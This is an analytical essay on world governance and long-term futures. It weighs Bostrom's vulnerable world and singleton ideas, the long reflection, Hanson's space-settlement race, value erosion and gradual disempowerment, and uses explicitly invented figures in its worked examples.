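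His conclusions are more cautious than this picture suggests. He called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argued that if the world is vulnerable, only much stronger policing and governance would protect it against dangers in general. This is a reason to favour both, roughly in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is. He did not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them, which he deliberately discussed very little. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* made this point in his defence after the essay criticised him for offering a single cure for every danger.

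The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Humanity could probably recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, which would meet Bostrom's standard of devastation, but it might never recover from a permanent tyranny. Anyone who cares mainly about the very long future should therefore demand more than a risk of devastation before accepting a world authority that nobody can remove.

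### A narrow task with a wide reach

Bostrom's argument supports an authority that would suppress only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and settle only those international disputes that could end in devastation. It would not need to set taxes, run schools or choose what humanity does with the galaxy. People would not have to trust its views on such matters, as long as it kept to those two tasks.

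The task still requires enormous power. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people today. Suppose each of them tries once a year to release a disease that could kill billions. The police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of preventing any release for a year. To have the same chance over a century, they could miss no more than about one in 7.6 million.

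The police would also suspect many innocent people. If one innocent person in a thousand looked dangerous, they would have eight million suspects, only 8,000 of them plotters. Bostrom expected that, after the destruction of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

An authority able to find and stop every bomb-maker could also find and stop every critic, so the limit would apply to how it used its power rather than how much it had. Bostrom added that his hypothesis does not require the authority to be legitimate, since a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures in an emergency.

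### Kant and Caplan on despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even with the danger of war, to a single power that absorbed the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a soulless despotism destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states that would renounce war with one another.

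Kant's prediction of collapse depends on conditions that technology may remove. A government whose messages travel by horse and whose officials can ignore them has trouble enforcing its laws over great distances, but one with worldwide surveillance and machines that follow its orders would not. But this makes his warning more serious, because a despotism that did not collapse could last indefinitely. His alternative, a league without the power to compel its members, could not stop a state that expected to win by striking first.

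The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more ("The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008, as quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2008). He admitted that this involved guesswork. His estimate allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. If nearly all the danger comes through world government, and one has a 50 per cent chance of forming in that time, the chance that it turns into a lasting tyranny is about 10 per cent. If one has only a 20 per cent chance of forming, the chance that it turns into a lasting tyranny is about 25 per cent.

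Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China changed after their most ruthless leaders died and less committed people succeeded them. Caplan therefore argues that, to last, a totalitarian state must choose its leaders' successors well. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he explained why this is difficult while freer countries exist. The regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, but what they see there weakens their faith in the system. In 1989, for example, a visit to an ordinary Texas supermarket shook Boris Yeltsin, who would soon lead Russia. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries for the regime to fall behind or for its future leaders to envy.

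The danger might also begin with sincere fears about survival. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan saw fascism and communism as movements that believed only great sacrifices could save the world from grave danger. He worried that threats such as climate change or engineered diseases could persuade states to unite under heavy surveillance. 80,000 Hours thinks that perpetual totalitarianism is much less likely than long-lasting totalitarianism. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad, and that voters, who already know little about national politics, would know even less about a global government.

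These objections are weaker against an authority that only controls weapons. Hundreds of governments would still run their own economies, schools and newspapers, so people could compare them and move between them. A future head of the authority would grow up in one of those countries and could see how the others lived. But these safeguards last only while the authority keeps to its limits. If it began to suppress criticism everywhere, people would soon have nothing better to compare it with, and would lose this protection when they most needed it.

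### Whether surveillance can stay limited

Bostrom quoted a warning by Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argued that officials might respect the law for many years, but that the system "would be difficult to dismantle" and would be too powerful a tool if the wrong people gained control of it. Bostrom accepted much of this. He wrote that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which does nothing until someone switches it on, creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

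Governments do stretch such powers. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States passed a law that let investigators obtain records relevant to terrorism, and later used it to collect the telephone records of most Americans. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2013, a court of appeals ruled against it in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. Independent institutions restored the limits in this case, and a world authority would need similar institutions that it could not control.

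Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces hidden where possible. In one version, the AI sends an anonymized copy of a suspicious recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves investigation.

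Dividing permission among more keyholders involves a trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing proper use. Suppose that five keyholders each have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a misuse and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a proper use, all independently. If all five must agree, they would allow one misuse in 100,000, but they would block 23 per cent of proper uses, which could be fatal in an emergency. If any three are enough, they would allow 0.9 per cent of misuses and block 0.1 per cent of proper uses. Neither rule protects against someone who can threaten the keyholders or build a second system without locks.

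He also argued that waiting could be riskier than building early. A surveillance system takes years to create, but governments might have only days to respond to a black ball. If they began in a panic, they would probably build something worse than they would have in calmer times, so a careful project could lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a careless one. The argument is fair if a crisis would lead governments to build such a system anyway. But if no black ball ever appears, the careful project would have created a danger needlessly.

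Smaller steps can avoid the dilemma. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy the machines, and could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. Bostrom recommended starting with measures like these, although they protect against only some black balls. They would also let people see whether limited surveillance stays limited before anyone extended it to the whole world.

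Another weakness of a preventive authority is that its task may never end. Bostrom thought that some vulnerabilities might be permanent, because no defence against a weapon is possible and the knowledge of how to make it cannot be erased. The authority would then have to last as long as civilisation, and people would have to trust it throughout.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill proposed a temporary period called the long reflection. It is the second of three phases in the strategy for humanity that Ord set out in his book *The Precipice* (2020), according to *What Is Existential Security*. Humanity would first reach existential security, then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best, and only after that set about achieving it.

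MacAskill explained the reasons for a long reflection in interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill argued that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes and would take them along if they settled the galaxy now, so they should first find out what is worth spreading. He imagined ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years, and on another occasion suggested a million years. Spending 10,000 years out of a billion on this question is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life choosing a career.

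AI could supply arguments and perhaps new experiences to learn from, but people would make the judgements. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and do it, because that would close off other options. He hoped that well-informed people with enough time would come to agree. If they did not, he would become more doubtful that morality has a correct answer, and different parts of civilisation might pursue different goals as a compromise.

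Ord thought the reflection needed only to give people enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each bold and possibly irreversible step, not a complete answer. He guessed that centuries or more of reflection would be worthwhile, and he compared the period to the Renaissance, with life and progress continuing in most areas.

How long people can safely reflect depends on the risk of existential catastrophe in the meantime. A steady risk of 1 per cent a century would be far too high for a reflection lasting a million years. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, Ord wrote, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. He described a risk budget that each generation should use carefully.

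### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argued that the pause would need far more control than its supporters realise. Many small decisions that people make separately still push society in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to broad, deep changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No single person decided, for instance, that most of humanity would live in cities, but nobody could now easily move everyone back to farms. Stopping such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or an epidemic, because the authority would have to supervise ordinary life as well as a few dangerous activities. Hanson thought such an authority should be called a world government.

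He also expected the pause to change people's values. After many generations in a static world devoted to discussion, people would come to think such a world proper and even ideal. If ending the pause required a broad consensus, a small group could block it every time, and the pause might last forever.

One reply is that the authority would need to forbid only choices that are irreversible in principle, such as launching self-copying probes or giving an AI permanent control. People could change their cities, customs and economies as much as they liked. This makes the task much smaller, but it leaves out most of what Hanson had in mind. If a change counts as reversible whenever someone could undo it, however difficult that would be, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. If the difficulty matters, the authority has to decide how much is too much, and a strict authority could forbid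 almost anything. The reply seems right for space settlement, where a few launches could determine the future of whole galaxies, but much weaker for culture.

Security and reflection may also be impossible to separate. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a new world order, but which world order is best is one of the questions people were supposed to reflect on first. The reference entry *Long reflection* similarly concludes that humanity faces constant trade-offs between lowering risk and keeping its options open. To design the reflection, people would need some of the wisdom it was supposed to produce.

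### Whether a pause would help people think

*The long reflection as the great stagnation* accepts the aim but argues that a pause could make people worse at moral thinking. Tribes that believed too many falsehoods could not hunt, and firms that misunderstand their customers lose money. A society without such tests might reward ideas for being enjoyable, fashionable or useful for demanding resources. Without growth, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to produce moral propaganda. Japan shut out most of the world for over two centuries, with no known great intellectual advance as a result, according to the essay.

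The essay acknowledges that economic growth might continue during the reflection, and that it uses a harsh interpretation to test the plan. MacAskill's own version, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), includes cultural diversity and fairly free migration, so that people can show which societies they prefer by moving to them. But he also wanted to keep any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, perhaps by limiting countries' populations. The essay points out that the most attractive countries might then have to close their borders, which would eliminate the evidence from migration. It recommends thinking about values while growing and settling space, not beforehand.

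That recommendation gives up the main benefit, since settlers who left before people had found their mistakes could spread those mistakes too far to correct. The concern about testing ideas is more persuasive. Science and engineering could test some ideas, and the proposal doesn't require people to stop doing either. It is less clear what would test purely moral ideas, with or without a pause. War and commerce reward beliefs that help people win and sell, and both rewarded slavery for thousands of years.

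*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are too flawed to build very powerful technologies, partly because they are bad at philosophy and don't notice it. It doubts that the problem is a lack of time. Fixing those flaws would take a long process that might not succeed. In a passage that MichaelA collected, Lukas Gloor made a related point about the value of leaving decisions to later generations. He argued that if careful and compassionate thinkers end up in control, most of the terrible futures will already have been avoided, because most of the danger lies in futures where such people never gain control. A plan for wise reflection therefore does little for anyone whose main worry is that the authority will be neither careful nor compassionate.

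### Viatopia

MacAskill later proposed the broader idea of viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows which. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but there could be others.

MacAskill contrasted this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have found most of their ideals appalling. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, as Karl Popper recommended. MacAskill thought this would not be enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them.

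He suggested things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He added features that would help it choose its direction, including keeping its options open, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. He called the list provisional.

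Viatopia avoids some of Hanson's objection because it does not require a general pause. A society could grow, change and perhaps even settle nearby planets while staying on track. But viatopia is harder to enforce or check than a ban on interstellar probes. People can tell whether such a ban is still in force, whereas they may disagree about whether society is on track, especially if they do not know where it is going. The stability that MacAskill wanted could also close some of the options he wanted to keep open, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn protect bad institutions as well as good ones.

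### Mistakes, endings and extensions

A preventive authority leaves different things open than a holding authority, which keeps the world safe and preserves its options for a limited period.

| | Preventive authority | Holding authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people could still correct | Most laws, customs and economic choices, which stay with separate countries | Most choices made during the period, because the authority blocks irreversible ones |
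| Mistakes that could be permanent | Missing a black ball, letting settlers leave with bad values, or building surveillance that nobody can remove | Missing a black ball, or letting people lose the wish or the ability to end the pause |
| Who decides when it ends | Perhaps nobody, because the danger may be permanent | Whoever judges that people have reflected enough |
| What could stop an extension | Countries that keep money, courts and some force of their own | The same, with an end date that applies unless others renew it |

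The holding authority keeps more options open if it gives up power on time. If it doesn't, it is probably the more dangerous of the two, because it controls settlement, new kinds of mind and anything else that could lock in the future. It also has a ready excuse to stay, because philosophical inquiry rarely has a clear end.

Ancient Rome shows that a term limit can work for a long time. For about three centuries, the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and the dictators gave up the office. Then Sulla took it without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. By their time, many soldiers depended on their general for land and rewards, so they followed him instead of the state. The written limit had depended on soldiers who would not help a dictator break it.

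A review that people can postpone is much weaker than a date on which power lapses. For example, if people reviewed a temporary authority every 50 years, with a 20 per cent chance of ending it each time, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 20 reviews. But if people got used to the authority, as Hanson expected, and the chance of ending it halved after each review, it would have a 65 per cent chance of lasting forever. A civilisation whose risks fall quickly can survive for the same mathematical reason.

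The authority should lose its powers automatically unless others vote to renew them, and each renewal could require a larger majority than the last. Ord suggested that people might use supermajorities to make irreversible options harder to choose, and permanent rule is irreversible. A black ball might still be a threat when the authority's term ends, so the rule could allow short extensions for a specific danger, with outsiders deciding whether the danger is real.

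### What a reliable handover is worth

A handover can reduce how much people need to trust the authority at the start, but only under certain conditions. Let *a* be the chance that the authority is wise and well-meaning when it takes power. Let *q* be the chance that such an authority hands over power with humanity's options intact, and *r* the chance that a bad one does so anyway because others make it. Let *g* be the chance that the people who take over achieve a lasting good future. If failing to hand over counts as bad rule, the chance of success is

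p = g × [a × q + (1 − a) × r].

Take the earlier example in which the alternative is worth 0.4, a good future 0.9 and a bad one 0. The break-even probability is then 44 per cent. A permanent controller whose good aims have a 90 per cent chance of lasting would need at least a 49 per cent chance of having good aims at the start. For the temporary authority, suppose that *q* is 95 per cent and *g* is 70 per cent. The necessary value of *a* depends on *r*. (All these figures are invented.)

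| Chance that a bad authority leaves anyway (*r*) | Chance of a good authority needed at the start (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 30% | 52% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 65% | None |

If a bad authority never leaves, people need more confidence in an authority with a limited term than in a permanent one, because they also have to rely on its successors. A limited term begins to help when a bad authority has about a one in three chance of leaving. If that chance is 60 per cent, people could accept an authority that was probably bad. No handover is reliable enough if *g*, the successors' chance of using their freedom well, is below 44 per cent, because the chance of success cannot exceed *g*.

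A temporary authority also doesn't have to know what makes a future good, as a permanent ruler must. It has to know which actions are dangerous or irreversible, which is easier for people to check. It also has less time to go wrong. With a yearly hazard of one in 1,000, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying sound for a century. A permanent controller would need a hazard 10,000 times lower to have the same chance of staying sound for a million years. The society that takes over from a temporary authority will eventually need a very low hazard too.

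Nearly everything depends on *r*, and the founders must raise it before the authority takes power. They could design the authority's military AIs to stop obeying it on the final day unless several independent bodies had renewed its mandate. Alignment good enough to preserve a constitution for millions of years should also be good enough to enforce an end date. Member countries could control the authority's funding and perhaps keep enough weapons to resist it, but they could also use those weapons to defeat a good authority or attack their neighbours.

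## A competitive world with no controller

Many people would prefer to have no world ruler, even a temporary one. The main argument against this is that, even without a great war or a black ball, competition between independent powers could slowly push civilisation towards a future almost nobody wanted, and no single power could stop it.

### Four coordination problems

In the paper that defines a singleton, Bostrom listed problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top:

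- Arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and which are expensive even if no war follows.
- A race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have shared.
- Extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of resources.
- Evolution towards kinds of life that people today would find appalling.

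The inequality problem is an odd reason for wanting a singleton, since whoever gained such a lead might become one. Bostrom answered that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Arms races are mainly a problem for a preventive authority to handle. The space race and the evolutionary problem are harder because they could end terribly even if everyone involved were peaceful and well-meaning.

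### The race for the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. Each "seed" lands at an unclaimed star, grows into a colony and sends out seeds of its own. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumed that settlers have varied values and enough independence to act on them, and that the wave has been spreading long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

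Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The expected number of new colonies is then

G = N/A.

A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but a smaller share of them survives a longer flight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that colonies at the front wait until they can launch 1,000 seeds, and that one seed in 500 survives. Each colony founds two more, so the population doubles every generation (G = 2). But a colony that launched only 500 seeds earlier would still replace itself, and its descendants would reach each new star sooner. If launching early saved 10 years per 1,000-year generation, they would be 10,000 years ahead after 1,000 generations. Settlers who leave even earlier can overtake any group with G above 1, so the process stops only when G = 1.

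This leads to Hanson's main result that, at a stable front, only one seed from each star survives, on average, to colonise another. The losses could be huge. If the danger is the same for every light year, making a seed twice as tough halves the danger it faces, which raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. A million tough seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones, so settlers would use up to a million times as many resources to make each tough seed.

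Settlers who spent part of their wealth on art, comfort or lasting cities would fall behind, and eventually nobody at the front would share their values. Others would fall behind by accident but keep the values of those at the front, and Hanson expected them to hurry after the front instead of settling down.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, so the loss may be smaller than his title suggests. Settlers in a hurry would ignore resources that took too long to yield a return, and he thought these could include most starlight and the mass of the stars. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 possible lives depends on collecting starlight over a star's whole lifetime, so much of that endowment might remain for slower settlers with other values. Hanson mentioned these later waves but did not model them. A second wave at 79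 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49.

The result also requires many generations. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, which gives selection plenty of time to work. If probes fly very long distances instead, few generations separate the builders from the most remote colonies, and competition has less opportunity to change the settlers' values.

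In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of settlers depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Settlers might strip their surroundings as fast as possible or disturb them as little as they can. A singleton in power during that era could decide which kind to send, and would not have to rule the colonies afterwards if the settlers' instructions could not change.

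### Minds without play or consciousness

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a similar danger that could arise without anyone leaving Earth. In one scenario, people copy human minds into software, and advances in neuroscience then let them divide those minds into modules for particular skills. A mind can rent a better arithmetic module instead of doing its own sums. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners, so they spread. More efficient competitors gradually replace minds that prefer to do their own thinking. The economy might end up as a network of modules with extraordinary technology but no conscious beings to enjoy it.

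This would happen only if consciousness made minds less competitive. If efficient thinking requires consciousness, or if the most productive combinations of skills resemble human minds, conscious beings would survive. Bostrom saw no good reason to be confident that they would, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

In his other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. He suggested that humour, music, dancing and art flourished partly because they display qualities that are hard to fake, such as health and intelligence. If employers and partners could inspect a mind directly, such displays would be a waste of time, and the fittest way of life might be endless repetitive work.

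A small advantage in growth would be enough for one group to dominate the population. Suppose 99 per cent of minds spend some of their time on play, while the other 1 per cent only work and copy themselves. If the ratio of workers to players rises by 0.5 per cent a year, workers make up about 60 per cent of the population after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 2,000. While there are new resources to claim, the players' numbers could still grow as their share fell, and they might not object. But once every resource has an owner, a falling share means fewer players.

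Bostrom proposed changing which traits evolution favours. A government could tax minds that only work and subsidise those that also play, until neither kind had an advantage. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours and eventually lose its power to them. The policy would have to cover every competitor and stay in force, so he thought only a singleton could reliably steer evolution. Whoever ran the policy would have to decide which kinds of life to subsidise, and a mistake would shape the population just as competition would have.

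### A future that nobody chose

Both dangers fall under the concept of an evolutionary future. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines this as a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count as one, because the parties still chose it.

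Assadi uses farming as a historical precedent. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replied that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

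The precedent of farming is good evidence that competition can override what most people want. It is less clear evidence that the result will be bad in the end, because farming also made possible the wealth, medicine and long lives that many people now enjoy.

Modern life may make competition seem weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cleaner, and they have not collapsed. Assadi gave two reasons why this freedom to make uncompetitive choices may be temporary. First, people today live far above subsistence, but growth in wealth must stop if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much. A growing population could then use up the surplus. Second, technology changes so quickly that a practice rarely has time to spread everywhere before something else becomes more useful. If technology levelled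 off, the most competitive practices would have time to displace the rest.

He identified three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want. It would have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the billion years that Earth may remain habitable.
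- Strong multilateral coordination could let independent powers give up such practices together. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey began to share out their fishing spots by lot and rotate them daily, and they enforced the scheme themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a community ignore its rivals. Before ships could reach them, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, faced no competition from farmers.

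If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi gave no figures. With invented inputs of 60, 70 and 50 per cent, the bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the bound falls to about 17 per cent.

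He concluded that people need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility, but the arithmetic requires a little less confidence than this suggests. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each safeguard, which is not extreme, puts each input at 20 per cent and gets a lower bound of 0.8 per cent. The true probability could be higher, however, since a world government might exist and still let competition continue. The formula also treats each safeguard as wholly present or absent, although partial coordination might preserve part of what people value.

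Assadi credits AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe with the term "value erosion" for the existential risk that an evolutionary future might pose. Such a future could plausibly be an existential catastrophe if the best futures are far better than merely good ones and the fittest ways of life are not reliably the best.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control to competition much sooner than this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that steady progress in AI could permanently remove people from control of civilisation, even without a sudden advance or any AI plotting against anyone. They thought economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. In the US, labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Governments need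 taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would no longer need people.

Competition would then push people out of decision-making. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a state that kept human officers would fear falling behind its rivals. Governments that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states do today. Culture could change in the same way. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited its harm. If AI systems could also hold and spread beliefs, a belief could flourish even as it harmed people.

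In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues described, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Governments could tax AI and share the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argued that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

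*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A financial crash or a revolt by unemployed voters might interrupt it while people still had enough influence to change the rules. This is a fair reason not to treat the process as automatic, but an interruption would protect people permanently only if they used it to change the incentives. Otherwise, companies and states would face the same pressures when progress resumed.

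A singleton would remove one of those pressures, because it would have no rival states to keep up with. But a world government with AI workers and soldiers would still not need its citizens, and could neglect them as easily as a competing state could. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to end the race between states, though whoever ended the race might still treat people badly.

### Expanding first and living well later

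Good values may not be much of a handicap in the race to settle space if the people who hold them are patient. Settlers who care about happiness or art could spread just as fast as those who care only about spreading, then turn to what they value once the race is over. Assadi credits this argument to Carl Shulman and a later elaboration of it to Paul Christiano.

A self-copying probe already has to store a great deal of information about navigation and engineering, so an instruction to build good lives at the end would add almost nothing to its mass. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. In an endless universe even that difference would eventually decide the race between probes, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel. Once the last reachable galaxies have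 owners, nobody has a reason to use resources on further expansion.

Hanson agreed that this could work for settlers who already controlled a large part of the front, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much patience.

Patience would not save the resources used up in the race. If patient settlers won half the stars, but everyone had to use up nine-tenths of their resources to keep pace, the patient settlers would have only 5 per cent of the original total, which they would also have to defend. Assadi therefore treats the plan as a case of defensive advantage, and adds that people might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future.

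The argument is more convincing for probes than for the crowded economy in Bostrom's scenarios, because the space race eventually ends. Minds that planned to work now and play later would have to reach a point after which rivals could no longer replace them, and on Earth that point might never come.

### Whether settlers would fight

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settling space would lead to endless conflict. Settlers in different places would evolve into many species, with their own minds, cultures and politics. They would have trouble understanding one another, and messages would take too long for any central government to keep the peace. Each civilisation would have reason to fear the others and might attack first. In an article for *Nautilus*, Torres concluded that colonisation could make humanity's annihilation more likely, assuming that no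 other species can colonise the universe.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejected nearly every step of Torres's argument. He argued that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives come from biological evolution, so there is little reason to expect them in beings that have left biology behind. He also thought war between stars would be extremely difficult, because defenders would have better information and shorter supply lines, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Attackers who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculated that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take all the energy in more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and at least tens of millions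 of years.

He added that distance makes government impossible only on the largest scales. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays in ancient empires.

Ćirković's argument about warfare is stronger than his argument about biology. Selection can act without genes on anything that copies itself with small differences, and software can do that very quickly. He seems to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where he argues that an AI whose only goal was to build spaceships would defeat one whose only goal was to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its values. He uses the example to show that selection would eliminate many strange goals, making the future less varied than Torres feared. But a universe full of spaceship-builders is close to what worried Hanson and Bostrom.

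Strong defences against interstellar attack would let settled systems keep their own way of life, as Assadi's third condition requires. They would not slow the race for unclaimed stars, because settlers in Hanson's model lose by arriving late, not by losing battles.

Torres proposed delaying colonisation for as long as possible. Ćirković objected that if diversity leads to war, it should be even more dangerous on Earth, where enemies live close together, so the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity everywhere. He thought history's worst crimes came from attempts to impose uniformity, and that much of this objection might apply to Bostrom's singleton too. He also pointed out that if aliens exist, a humanity that stayed at home would leave the universe to them and, if Torres was right about war, would be an easy target.

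A world authority enforcing a ban on leaving Earth would need to watch every launch site for as long as the ban lasted. Torres's argument therefore gives little support to people who want to avoid both a controller and an arms race, because the ban would require something very like a controller.

### What an evolved future would be worth

Hanson has been more willing than Bostrom to let values evolve. He has argued that values have always changed and that people today would have shocked many of their ancestors, so descendants with strange values are not necessarily a disaster. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve one century's customs forever, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's first scenario. Hunter-gatherers and farmers disagreed about how to live, but both could enjoy their lives, whereas a network of unconscious modules would contain nobody who valued anything.

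Competition also corrects some mistakes, as Bostrom acknowledged, because rivals may overtake a state that stagnates. Assadi cites Hanson's related worry that a world government might "rot", as organisms, companies and legal systems seem to, because it would have no competitors to keep it working well.

This dispute partly determines how much trust to demand of a singleton. With the invented inputs used earlier, a world without a world government has a 35 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.5) of an evolutionary future. Suppose all other outcomes in that world are worth 0.7 on average, a good singleton is worth 0.9 and a bad one is worth 0. The break-even probability is then as follows.

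| Value of an evolutionary future | Expected value without a singleton | Chance of lasting good rule a singleton needs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 31% |
| 0 | 0.46 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 70% |

Someone who expects evolution to fill the universe with miserable workers should accept a singleton with less than a one-in-three chance of ruling well. Someone who shares Hanson's more relaxed view should demand more than twice that, even if both agree completely about how likely competition is to decide the future. (The table leaves out the risk that a divided world destroys itself, which would lower every figure in the last column.)

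Assadi left open how good an evolutionary future would be, and doubted that people could do much to prevent one. Anyone who thinks competition usually overrides human choices should also doubt that a deliberate plan will stop it. He warned that trying to create a world government could make a lasting global tyranny more likely, and thought promoting coordination between independent powers might be more promising.

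## Several powers that check each other and bargain

Independent powers might avoid competing until nothing worth having is left by deterring one another from attacking and settling their differences by agreement for as long as civilisation lasts. Assadi allowed for this by including strong coordination and a defensive advantage, as well as a world government, among the conditions that could prevent value erosion.

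### What a singleton gives up

Bostrom listed the disadvantages of a singleton in the same 2005 paper that defined it. Any state can turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation turns bad with it.

Separate states also limit the damage a bad one can do, a protection that people under a bad singleton would lack. Rivals may overtake a bad state or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. Several of these happened to East Germany. Around three million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many of those who stayed could watch West German television. In 1989 they forced their government from power, and a year later East Germany joined West Germany.

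Bostrom also mentioned the burden of extra bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while other powers can still resist, though he added that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too. A good singleton could recover some of the lost protection by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. This would help if one region adopted a ruinous economic policy, but not if the fault lay in the singleton itself.

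### The arithmetic of one basket

Suppose that any power has a 60 per cent chance of being good. A good power achieves all the value possible with the resources it controls, and a bad one achieves none. (The figures in these examples are invented.) If one power controls everything, the expected value is 60 per cent of the maximum. If ten independent powers control a tenth each, it is

10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6,

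which is exactly the same.

| | One power | Ten independent powers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the possible value | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 49 | 15 |
| Chance of achieving nothing | 40% | about 1 in 9,500 |
| Chance of achieving everything | 60% | 0.6% |

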